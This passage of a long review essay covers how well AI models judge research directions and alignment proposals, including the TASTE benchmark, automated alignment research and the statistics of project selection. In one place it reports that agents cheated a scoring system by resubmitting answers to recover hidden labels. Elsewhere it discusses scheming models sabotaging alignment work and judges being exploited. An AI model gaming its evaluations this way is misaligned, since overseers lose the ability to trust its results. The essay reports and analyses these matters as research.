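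The agents matched researchers much more often on what to study than on how to study it. One human paper, for example, dealt with models built from many specialised parts, called experts, which are slow to load into memory. The paper's method was to retrain the component that selects experts so that it would reuse recently loaded ones. One AI proposal addressed the same problem by leaving the model unchanged and trying to load the right experts ahead of time. This approach is plausible but doesn't count as a match.

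Some of the gap may come from the set-up. The 2026 authors could react to papers and models that appeared in early 2026, while the agents could use only a frozen library. A group of 300 proposals also has fewer chances to match than thousands of papers do. But when the researchers generated as many proposals as there were human papers, matching stayed well below the human level. The benchmark also leaves out the strongest models of late 2026. The six models tested include Llama 4 Scout from 2025 and small, cheap models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

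### Choosing the next step in a project

Researchers also have to decide what to do next within a project. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave eight models the goal and results of each of 19 machine learning papers. For each paper, the models chose between a future direction its authors had recommended and one taken from a similar paper.

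Each model chose between the two directions in all 80 pairs twice, once in each order. Depending on the model, it chose the authors' direction both times on 45% to 67.5% of pairs and the borrowed direction both times on 15% to 36%. On the remaining pairs, its choice changed with the order. Random guessing would choose the authors' direction both times on 25% of pairs, and the borrowed direction both times on another 25%.

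A higher score doesn't necessarily mean better taste. A very simple rule, choosing whichever option is closer in wording and subject to the project description, would match the authors on 64 of the 80 pairs (80%), more than any of the eight models. People don't always agree with the authors either. In a pilot, ten participants chose the authors' direction 61% of the time. Authors may also recommend directions they don't intend to pursue.

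On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently preferred the borrowed direction, so models from different companies seem to share some preferences. When models disagreed with authors who had proposed a new method or application, they often chose to scale up or generalise the existing work instead. Most of the disagreements persisted when Trehan and Chopra reworded the question, even when they asked the models to predict what the authors would choose.

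Anthropic compared models' suggestions with people's choices at 129 decision points in real sessions with its coding agent between January and March 2026, according to Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history*. It showed the models the work up to each point and asked what should happen next. Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the person's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the older Claude Opus 4.5.

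Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person could have chosen better, which favours the models. Suppose a person and a model each choose well 70% of the time, independently of each other. Among the decisions the person got wrong, the model will have chosen better in 70%, even though the two are equally good overall. A score of 64% on such cases is therefore no evidence that a model has better judgment than people. The difference between the two models is more informative because both faced the same decisions.

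### Comparing the questions themselves

Hall and Myers had graders judge proposals directly, without using citations or later papers. They asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model made 15 attempts after reading summaries of 22 papers by the political scientist Jim Snyder. Doctoral students and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which were which. The graders judged separately which design would answer its question more convincingly and which question would teach us more.

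GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but almost all the models released since January 2026 have won more often than they have lost. The newer models had learned to look for natural experiments, situations in which chance or a rule treats similar people differently. In *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, the journalist 杨 (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of the comparisons on design. Only Claude Fable 5.1 was clearly better than Snyder at choosing questions, and no OpenAI model won even half the time on that measure.

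This is the clearest evidence so far that experimental taste has improved faster than problem selection, but the test of questions puts the models at a disadvantage. It compares highly cited successes from Snyder's long career with every usable attempt by a model. Snyder could also choose questions that were still open at the time, while the models had to find other questions that were equally important. Hall and Myers told the graders to assume that the answers were not already known, which removes only part of this disadvantage.

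The human graders also showed no consistent agreement about which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a political science question is a meaningful target, or whether people value a question partly because a person asked it. The low scores suggest that the graders shared some preference on average. But if they can't agree on particular questions, a model can learn little from their choices, and a laboratory would have trouble noticing when the model had improved.

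### Does matching reward conformity?

IdeaTaste gives a proposal credit if it resembles what researchers did next. This scoring rewards a system for following the fashion and gives it no credit for a correct idea that researchers neglected, even though the most valuable proposals may be those that nobody else thought of.

To try to answer this, the benchmark study had eleven experienced reviewers assess 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without telling them which was which. Half of the AI proposals matched a human paper and half did not. If the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, reviewers should have judged them favorably.

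| Average score out of 100 | AI proposals with a match | AI proposals without a match | Human papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 39 | 38 | 49 |
| Feasibility | 66 | 61 | 75 |
| Expected success | 54 | 47 | 71 |

The reviewers expected the unmatched proposals to succeed less often, and the researchers conclude that these are weaker directions rather than missed opportunities. The evidence for this is modest. Matched and unmatched proposals received nearly the same overall ratings, so the conclusion depends on the ratings for feasibility and expected success. Reviewers also identified 86% of the AI proposals as written by AI, which may have lowered the scores they gave. And the reviewers belong to the same community whose choices serve as the standard, so they will probably overlook any good ideas that the community overlooks.

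Comparing the six models strengthens the conformity objection. The table uses idea matching in machine learning systems, in the version where agents could read one another's proposals.

| Source | Human ideas matched | Reviewers' overall rating | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.0% | 23 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.3% | 36 | 59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 39 | 51 |
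| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.5% | 44 | 47 |
| K2 Horizon | 1.3% | 43 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.9% | 47 | 62 |
| Human papers | 13.6% | 49 | 71 |

The models that matched more human ideas received lower ratings, in almost perfect reverse order. Llama 4 Scout matched the most, so choosing a model by matching score would have selected it, but reviewers rated its proposals lowest. Perhaps its proposals were vague, which would make them resemble many papers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the fewest, yet reviewers rated its proposals above the human papers for soundness and contribution. With six models and 16 proposals from each, this pattern could be partly chance.

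A match with later research is some evidence that a proposal is sensible, since researchers often have good reasons for the problems they choose. But matching is a poor target for training, because it would reward a model only for proposing work that researchers were already about to do. The benefit of using the model would be limited to doing that work sooner.

### When predictions become recommendations

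*Automating Pursuitworthiness*, by the philosopher Khosrowi, examines systems that predict future research and recommend what to study. Philosophers use "pursuitworthiness" to mean how much an idea deserves further work. Khosrowi's basic objection is that developers treat predictions of what researchers will study as recommendations of what they should study.

Suppose a system predicts that someone will soon study whether a certain material has a useful electrical property. The prediction may be accurate because the theory points that way, because the subject has plenty of funding, or because experts on the material happen to work with experts on the property. A system trained to predict will use all three, but only the theory is a reason to think the study is worth doing. Khosrowi adds that a project also isn't good merely because nobody would otherwise attempt it.

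Some developers try to avoid simple imitation. Khosrowi describes a system by Sourati and Evans that takes into account which scientists know about which materials and who works with whom, so it can search for promising hypotheses that people are unlikely to reach themselves. This deals with the conformity problem only if the system has an independent way to tell a promising hypothesis from a strange one. An experiment can often settle that in materials science, but many alignment questions have no such test.

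Khosrowi also worries that systems trained on past research will recombine familiar ideas and make science more uniform. The mathematical proofs of 2026 count against the broadest version of this claim, since at least one contains a new construction. The worry about uniformity has better evidence behind it. Ajith and colleagues had their models generate a year of imaginary AI papers, adding each day's output to the literature that later papers could build on. The imaginary papers were less varied than the real ones from the same period. Their distance from the original literature stayed about the same throughout the year, but they became more alike.

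Data about past research also can't settle whether to study a rare disease or a common one, because that depends partly on what people think matters. People could set the goals and leave the system to find the best way to reach them, but Khosrowi argues that researchers often discover their goals along the way. Work on machine learning raised questions about bias and fairness that few people had asked beforehand, and these changed what researchers studied. A system that optimised for the original goals could have missed those questions.

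The hardest problem for evaluation is that recommendations change what people do. Philosophers call predictions that affect their own outcomes performative. Suppose a system predicts that ten topics will grow, and four would have grown anyway. If researchers trust the list and take up five of the others, nine of the ten predictions come true. The system's accuracy rises from 40% to 90%, although it has become no better at identifying important topics.

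People may well follow such a list. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with the help of an AI agent. Where more than one choice was reasonable, the experimenters randomly assigned which option the agent would favour. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If there were two options, analysts who ignored the agent would have agreed with it about half the time. The random assignment shows that the agent's preference caused much of the agreement, even though that preference contained no information about which option was better. People may hold firmer views about what to spend a year on than about how to analyse data, though.

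Khosrowi distinguishes several effects a recommender could have. It could speed up research that would have happened anyway, open up good directions people would have missed, or steer them away from dead ends. It could also lead them into new dead ends, or draw them away from good projects they would otherwise have started. Once researchers act on its predictions, nobody can tell from its accuracy which of these effects it had, because nobody sees what the researchers would have studied without it.

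## Judging alignment research proposals

Much alignment research concerns AI systems that don't exist yet, so researchers test an idea on today's models and then have to judge how far the result will apply to more capable ones. A chemist who proposes a new catalyst, by contrast, can usually name an experiment that would show whether it works. There is no agreed way to score some alignment work, such as an argument about how an AI system might come to deceive its overseers. The field is young, and part of its work appears outside journals. Anthropic, for example, published the two automation projects described below on its Alignment Science Blog.

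Findings that depend on citation records are less reliable for alignment research, some of which appears in blog posts. Measuring atypicality requires journal data, and the disruption index requires complete reference lists and years of later papers. Citation databases may have none of this information for a blog post. Judges trained on citations or journal tiers have the same problem, because those labels cover alignment research poorly.

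Findings about how people judge research should apply better to alignment, since they don't depend on where a field publishes. Reviewers in machine learning and medicine agree only weakly and recognise poor work more reliably than exceptional work. Alignment researchers read proposals under much the same conditions, so the same is probably true of them. Si and colleagues found that ratings of AI-written ideas fell once researchers carried them out. That should also apply to alignment, since the ideas were about language models, as is most empirical alignment research.

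### Alignment problems with a score

Some alignment problems do have a measurable target, and agents already do well on them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied how to train a strong model using only the error-prone labels of a weaker one. People may face a similar problem when they supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

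gap recovered = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy).

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 70% has recovered 0.5 of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on data about which chatbot answers people prefer, and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

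The improvement didn't fully carry over to other settings. One of the agents' two best-studied methods also worked on mathematics and coding, but the other failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which could be noise. The agents also found ways to cheat. They could submit answers as often as they liked, so they worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose.

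*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) extended the approach to ten problems, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that improved a small model on several benchmarks at once. The score was the geometric mean of the share of possible improvement achieved on each benchmark. A method that achieved 40%, 40% and 0% would score zero rather than the ordinary average of 27%, so agents couldn't succeed by neglecting one benchmark.

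The leading methods improved the models on all ten problems, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with alignment experience to propose methods for seven of the problems, giving them up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents had an advantage because they could revise their methods after seeing results, while the researchers could not. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck.

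The methods may also have made the models less useful. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points.

Agents did no better in 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea than in 30 where they chose their own direction. In the weak-to-strong project, however, giving each agent a different broad direction sped up progress, apparently because agents without one soon converged on a few approaches. Wen and colleagues therefore ask "whether we need taste or just diversity". Diversity doesn't seem to fully explain progress, because the variety of ideas in the later project stayed flat or fell slightly while scores kept rising. The results may differ because the later agents began with a shared survey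 of published methods.

Taste matters less in both projects because an agent can easily test a hundred methods and keep the best. But people had already chosen the problems and how to measure success. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Chen and colleagues add that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Someone still has to notice those failures and decide they deserve attention.

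### How researchers rated the TASTE proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark published in August 2026, tests whether models can judge proposals for alignment and other AI safety research when no such score exists. A model gets two short proposals and has to pick the one an experienced researcher preferred.

Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals. It then wrote new proposals in answer to 45 questions, and several rounds of selection left three for each question, or 135 in total. Each describes a problem, research questions and planned experiments. The selection favoured proposals that resembled the human-written ones, which raised their quality but made them less novel. TASTE is therefore a weak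 test of whether a judge can recognise a good idea that looks unfamiliar.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored the proposals. A score of 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, and 5 meant one at the level of an experienced full-time researcher. Four of the researchers read the proposals for each question, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed disagreements and could change their scores. They spent about ten minutes on each proposal in total. They marked their confidence for each question as weak, medium or strong.

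Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, so partners couldn't raise the agreement figure just by persuading each other.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The main reported improvement, from 53% to 68%, compares all judgments before discussion with only the most confident ones afterwards. Across all judgments, agreement didn't rise after discussion, ending at 49%. Among confident judgments, it rose from 59% to 68%, but with 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after, the increase could be due to chance. Discussion also didn't make different panels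 agree in the reconstructed NIH reviews.

### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

Baig and colleagues wanted benchmark pairs with a clear winner, so they kept only those in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They also paired proposals written for different questions, which gave them many more comparisons. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances reduced the set to 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals.

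For many of these pairs, no second researcher read both proposals. Baig and colleagues therefore estimated human agreement by drawing a score for each proposal from the researchers who hadn't discussed it with the person who set the label. The higher score matched the label 77% of the time. That figure would have been between 70% and 82% if they had dropped different pairs to meet the limit. In their summary, they also report a more common measure, which uses only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. It gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs.

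Neither figure is the highest score a model could reach. Suppose two people judge a pair independently, and each picks the better proposal with probability q. They agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²,

which is 77% when q is about 87%. A judge who always picked the better proposal would then match about 87% of the labels, because the labels themselves would be wrong 13% of the time.

The labels also come from very few people. Of the 92 labels, one researcher set 38 and another set 27, which together make up 71%. Four of the ten researchers set none, although their scores helped to check the others. All ten judged the proposals as possible projects for a four-month fellowship, so a high score on TASTE would be weak evidence of good judgment about a five-year programme. The labels are based only on how valuable researchers expect the proposals to be, because nobody has carried them out.

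### How the models did

Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, plus or minus about ten points. Baig and colleagues could not distinguish the other models' scores from guessing, including those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do very well on general tests of AI agents. More thinking helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% on its lowest reasoning setting, but it helped no other model in both test formats.

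Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Averaging over both orders removes this direct effect, but the models whose answers changed most still scored lower.

The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Researchers and models had instructions to judge the ideas themselves, because every proposal answered its question well enough. When both proposals answered the same question, in 42% of cases the models chose mainly by how well each one answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs with a shared question.

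This habit may account for much of the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about four of the other 18. Random guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time, so the model seems to have tended to pick the proposal researchers liked less in these pairs. A consistent error should be easier to correct than a lack of judgment.

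Which model scores highest depends on the set-up. When Baig and colleagues added examples of the researchers' earlier judgments to the instructions, Kimi K3 reached 66%, ahead of Fable 5 at 59%, while Opus 5 got worse. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked. Because two people supplied most of the labels, a model could raise its score this way without getting better at judging research.

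Readers objected that the researchers had talked through their judgments and the models had not. One of the benchmark's authors accepted that it would be more precise to say that models did worse than researchers who had discussed the proposals in pairs. The published scores also cover only models released by August 2026, so they leave out Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which did better than the best human experts on TasteVal's test of experimental taste.

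### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the disagreements by cause.

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what experiments would show or how future AI would behave | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
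| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered its question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

More careful reading, clearer writing and a literature search could remove about a third of these disagreements. AI systems could help with all three, even if their own preferences are no better than chance.

Disagreements are harder to resolve when researchers expect different results, but experiments can sometimes settle them. If two researchers disagree about whether a safety technique that works on one model will work on another, a laboratory can try it. If they disagree about systems that nobody has built, the experiment has to wait until those systems exist. No experiment can settle how much weight to give importance over tractability, so even a perfect forecaster of results couldn't tell researchers who disagree about that weight which proposal to choose.

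### Rating arguments and completing papers

People may agree about particular arguments even when nobody knows the right answer to the question. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) collects 951 critiques of positions in AI safety, philosophy and other subjects. Experts rated how central each critique's target was to the position, how much damage the critique did, and whether its claims were correct.

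One position in the collection is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all her beliefs are true. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique almost no credit, because the premise is only about what someone believes. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, rated the critique 0.9 out of 1.

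The ratings share a weakness with TASTE's labels, since one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly every critique. The best model of mid-2025, GPT-5, had an error of 0.080 when ranking critiques of the same position, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Letting models reason at length made little difference. Cooper and colleagues suspect this is because companies train models to reason mainly on mathematics and code.

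Newer models do better. In August 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combined a larger set of 1,461 arguments with tests of logical consistency and decision theory. Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6 out of 100. The estimated ceiling is about 91 rather than 100 because human ratings are noisy. Leading models' scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024.

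Yet Opus 5 scored close to chance on TASTE. Judging an argument someone has already stated may be a different skill from predicting which of two plans researchers would learn more from. TASTE may also be too small, and its labels too personal, to detect moderate skill.

A study from July 2026 tested models against finished papers instead of expert ratings. The researchers took four recent AI safety papers, kept only the main finding of each, and asked seven models to predict the follow-up experiments. With 64 proposals per attempt, the models together found all eight hidden experiments in one paper but only two of seven in another. The five they missed involved a training technique that did not appear in the text they were shown. Fable 5 did no better than the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 on any of the four papers.

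Critics questioned the study's claim that Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 had memorised one of the papers, because Haiku 4.5 came out before that paper did. The study had asked models whether they recognised the text, and weaker models may say yes regardless. The study's author accepted that the cutoff dates were wrong and the test was poor, and then asked the models to name the authors instead. None could name any of the disputed paper's six. The critic who raised the problem didn't think it invalidated the main results, and was more worried about the small number of papers.

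As with IdeaTaste, a model gets no credit for a useful experiment that the authors didn't run. Several proposals that didn't match looked reasonable to the researchers, so a low score can mean that a paper took an unusual approach rather than that the models planned badly.

### Whether people can check automated alignment research

Agents have made fast progress on problems whose solutions can be scored, but researchers disagree about how much this will help with the rest of alignment. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic. The first goal in Carlsmith's plan is an AI system that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts, which is much less demanding than building a safe superintelligence. Carlsmith expects that reaching this goal will mostly take more of the empirical work people already do, rather than major conceptual advances that experiments can't test.

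Empirical work is easier to check than conceptual work, so people could automate it first and use the extra labour to improve how they check everything else. Agents could run many experiments on scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. One method breaks a hard question into smaller ones, and another has two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Agents could also study models' internal workings and test how behaviour learned on one task carries over to another. Better methods for checking would make it safer to hand conceptual research over to agents.

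Companies also have commercial reasons to solve many of these problems, because they want AI to work on product design and medicine, where good work is hard to measure too. But Carlsmith concedes that the plan could fail. A large team of ordinary online workers probably couldn't evaluate new string theory, even with AI systems debating it for them, and experts might likewise be unable to evaluate more advanced AI research. Carlsmith also warns that an AI system secretly pursuing its own aims could sabotage the work.

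*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), argues that automating alignment research could go badly wrong even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. The paper focuses on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. These include choosing which research directions deserve resources, working out what a test on today's models implies for a more capable one, and combining many studies into a single estimate of whether the more capable model is safe.

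People also make mistakes on these tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems may also make kinds of mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for, and can produce more research than people can read carefully. Some arguments may eventually be too difficult for people to follow.

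Errors shared by copies of one model would also make the combined evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose ten studies each find evidence that a new model is not scheming, meaning that it isn't secretly pursuing its own aims. Each result is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. Starting from even odds, ten independent results reduce the chance of scheming to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies rest on the same false assumption, and that a scheming model would then produce the same good results as a safe one. The good results are now

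0.1 + 0.9/1,024, or about 0.101,

times as likely from a scheming model as from a safe one, which makes the chance of scheming 0.101/1.101, or about 9%. Someone who treated the studies as independent would underestimate the danger by a factor of more than 90, even if every study reported its own results correctly.

Most sciences correct mistaken judgments over time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether, and the field gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory counted against it. In alignment, however, an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

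The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Carlsmith accepts that combining evidence into a safety case is partly conceptual work, and Bowkis and colleagues also want more research on scalable oversight. They differ mainly on how much empirical success will help. To test an oversight method, researchers need questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, or finished research that a model hasn't seen. Success on either wouldn't prove that the method works on questions no expert can answer.

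The experiments so far support parts of both positions. Chen and colleagues' work is good evidence for Carlsmith's first step, since agents can already find useful training methods when benchmarks exist. TASTE is evidence for the difficulty that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Only 65 of 353 comparisons came with strong confidence after discussion, and agreement was clearly above chance only for those. Human preferences are therefore a usable training signal for perhaps a fifth of such comparisons, probably the easier ones.

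### Whether a taste benchmark also helps capabilities research

Some critics think benchmarks like TASTE could do harm. One objected that TASTE is almost the same as a benchmark for general research taste, which Anthropic could use to train better models. If so, it would also speed up capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more powerful, and alignment might fall further behind.

One of TASTE's authors replied that companies will improve models' taste on problems with clear scores anyway, because tests for those problems are easier to build and train on. Taste for problems without a score may not improve at the same rate, and alignment depends on it more. The author also doubted that training on one benchmark would transfer widely, since models would probably be much stronger by now if it did. TASTE is small, so its main contribution may be its method for collecting more reliable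 judgments. The author conceded that capabilities researchers could also use that method, and that training may transfer more widely in future.

Practice on TASTE won't help much with alignment problems outside the benchmark unless it improves a model's judgment about other research. An improvement that broad could easily help capabilities research too, because both fields run similar experiments on similar models. To favour alignment, the training would have to improve judgments that alignment researchers need much more often than capabilities researchers do, such as whether evidence from a weak model still applies to a stronger one. TASTE doesn't measure that skill separately, so a higher score wouldn't show which field had gained more.

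## What a weak predictor is worth when many projects are chosen

Claude Fable 5 was right on only 60% of TASTE's pairs, and the correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations is seldom much above 0.3. Such a weak predictor helps little in choosing between two projects, but it can be valuable to someone who picks a few dozen out of thousands. When a small share of projects produces much of the impact, choosing those projects even slightly more often considerably raises the average impact of the projects chosen.

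### The gain from selection

Suppose that the logarithm of a project's impact follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that a predictor's scores correlate with it at r. A project that scores s standard deviations above average then has an expected impact of

exp(rσs − r²σ²/2)

times the average for all projects. To see why, note that among projects with this score, the logarithm of impact is on average rσs higher than usual, and its variance is σ²(1 − r²) instead of σ². When a quantity's logarithm follows a bell curve, its average is exp(mean + variance/2). Dividing the average for these projects by the average for all projects leaves the formula.

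The table uses σ = 1.5, which means the top 1% of projects produce about 20% of all the impact. It also uses s = 2.5, about the score to expect from the best of 100 candidates.

| Correlation r | Pairwise accuracy | Expected impact (average project = 1) | Chance of being in the true top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 1.4 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 2.8 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 6.3 | 15% |

A judge that is right about only 60% of pairs can therefore nearly triple the expected impact. Yet 19 out of 20 projects chosen this way are outside the true top 1%, and half of them do worse than the average candidate. The gain comes mostly from a few large successes, so a funder that backs only one or two projects will probably not get it.

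If project outcomes are independent, 50 such projects have about a 92% chance of including at least one in the top 1%, compared with about 40% for 50 projects picked at random. Finding 50 projects that score this high takes roughly 8,000 candidates. Few human funders see that many, but agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals for IdeaTaste.

The gain also depends on how unequal projects are. The variances in the Q model imply a σ of about 1.07 for physics papers, which lowers the gain at r = 0.3 from 2.8 to 2.1. If σ were 0.5, the gain would be 1.4.

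### Converting accuracy into correlation

Studies of AI judges usually report pairwise accuracy, so using the selection formula means running the earlier conversion, 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, in reverse:

r = sin(π × (pairwise accuracy − 1/2)).

The conversion works because a judge ranks a pair correctly when the difference in scores has the same sign as the difference in impact. If scores and log-impact jointly follow a bell curve, these differences do too, with the same correlation r, and the formula gives the chance that their signs match. It assumes that there are no ties and that pairs are drawn at random from the same pool as the projects to be chosen. TASTE's pairs had wide gaps in researchers' scores, so converting Fable 5's 60% to a correlation of 0.3 would probably overstate the model's ability.

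*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* describes a model trained on scientists' ratings of AI-written hypotheses. In biology, the model correctly predicted which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated more novel 69% of the time. For comparison, the paper reports that peer reviewers at 46 conferences agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time. These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.56 and 0.34.

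The comparison favours the model because one scientist rated both hypotheses in each of its pairs. The two papers in each conference pair had different reviewers, and differences in how harshly they scored lowered their agreement.

The 0.56 is also a correlation with expert opinions about novelty, not with impact. If those opinions correlate with impact at 0.3, and the model's predictions contain no other information about impact, their correlation with impact is 0.56 × 0.3, or about 0.17. At s = 2.5 the gain is then about 1.8, compared with 5.8 if 0.56 is wrongly used as the correlation with impact.

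### How the gain disappears

High scores are partly luck, so chosen projects will usually turn out worse than their scores suggest, an effect called regression to the mean. At r = 0.3, a project that scores 2.5 standard deviations above average is on average only 0.75 standard deviations above it in log-impact. Someone who took the score at face value would expect more than 40 times the median impact, but the typical result is about three times the median. The formula already allows for this, but a laboratory ignores it if it promises its funders the larger figure or abandons the method when that figure fails to appear.

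A predictor that is usually a little wrong but occasionally very wrong causes a more serious problem. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 candidate projects, and its predictor correlates with log-impact at 0.3 for 995 of them. The other five are ordinary projects that it scores above all the rest, perhaps because their descriptions contain features it learned to score highly.

| Projects chosen | Average impact without the five errors | Average impact with them |
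|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

The errors hardly matter to a laboratory that picks 100 projects, but a laboratory that picks five gets no benefit from selection. More generally, if the errors follow a bell curve, a stricter cut-off keeps raising the expected impact of the chosen projects. But if extreme errors are much more common than extreme successes, the highest scores are mostly due to error, and the expected impact of the top projects falls back towards the average.

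Training an idea generator on a judge's scores makes this worse, because the generator will learn to produce proposals that the judge overrates, much as the weak-to-strong agents exploited their scoring system. Bad proposals like those five will then no longer be rare.

The formula also assumes that a project is useless at worst, but an alignment project that makes an unsafe system look safe does harm, and it might score well.

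### Errors that every copy shares

Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If each judge's scores correlate with log-impact at r and with the other judges' scores at ρ, the average of n judges correlates with log-impact at

r × √(n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)).

| Judges, each with r = 0.3 | One judge | Ten judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors (ρ = 0.09) | 0.30 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
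| Agreement like the conference reviewers' (ρ = 0.34) | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Near-identical copies (ρ = 0.9) | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The last value of ρ is made up, but the true value for copies of one model with the same instructions could well be high. Ten copies would then cost ten times as much as one and be hardly more accurate. Adding one model from a different company, or one person, would probably improve accuracy more than adding a hundred more copies.

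Shared errors also reduce the benefit of choosing many projects. If there is a 30% chance that all 50 chosen projects depend on the same false assumption, the chance of at least one great success can't exceed 70%, however many projects the laboratory adds.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* includes a simulation of this trade-off. In the simulation, AI increases the number of studies, which averages out random errors, but it also makes the remaining errors more alike and hides results that show no effect. Knowledge grows fastest at an intermediate level of AI use, and this level is lower for mature fields. The researchers present the simulation as an illustration, and its outcome follows from their assumptions.

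### When everyone picks the best project

So far, a single researcher or agent has been choosing projects from a list. When many choose separately, the best choice for each can be poor for the group, because a second solution to the same problem usually adds less than the first.

Suppose ten agents face ten projects. The most valuable project is worth 10 if somebody solves it, and the average value of the ten is 6. Each attempt succeeds or fails independently. The table shows the expected total value when all the agents take the most valuable project, when each agent draws a project at random, and when somebody assigns one agent to each project.

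| Chance that an attempt succeeds | All on the best project | Random draw | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 39 | 60 |
| 20% | 8.9 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| 5% | 4.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

Spreading attempts across projects is far better when the projects are easy, but when they are very hard, it is better to put all ten attempts on the most valuable one. Any single attempt will probably fail, so the other nine are useful as backups. This holds only if the attempts are independent. If ten copies of one model always succeed or fail together, the value of putting them all on the best project falls from 4.0 to 0.5 in the bottom row.

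Human scientists acting in their own interest can spread themselves efficiently across problems, but they don't always. In *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016) reach this conclusion using economic models of scientists who weigh the rewards of a major discovery against the other work they would have to drop. Sharing partial results, which many people expect to speed up discovery, can even slow it down if it discourages important contributors from joining.

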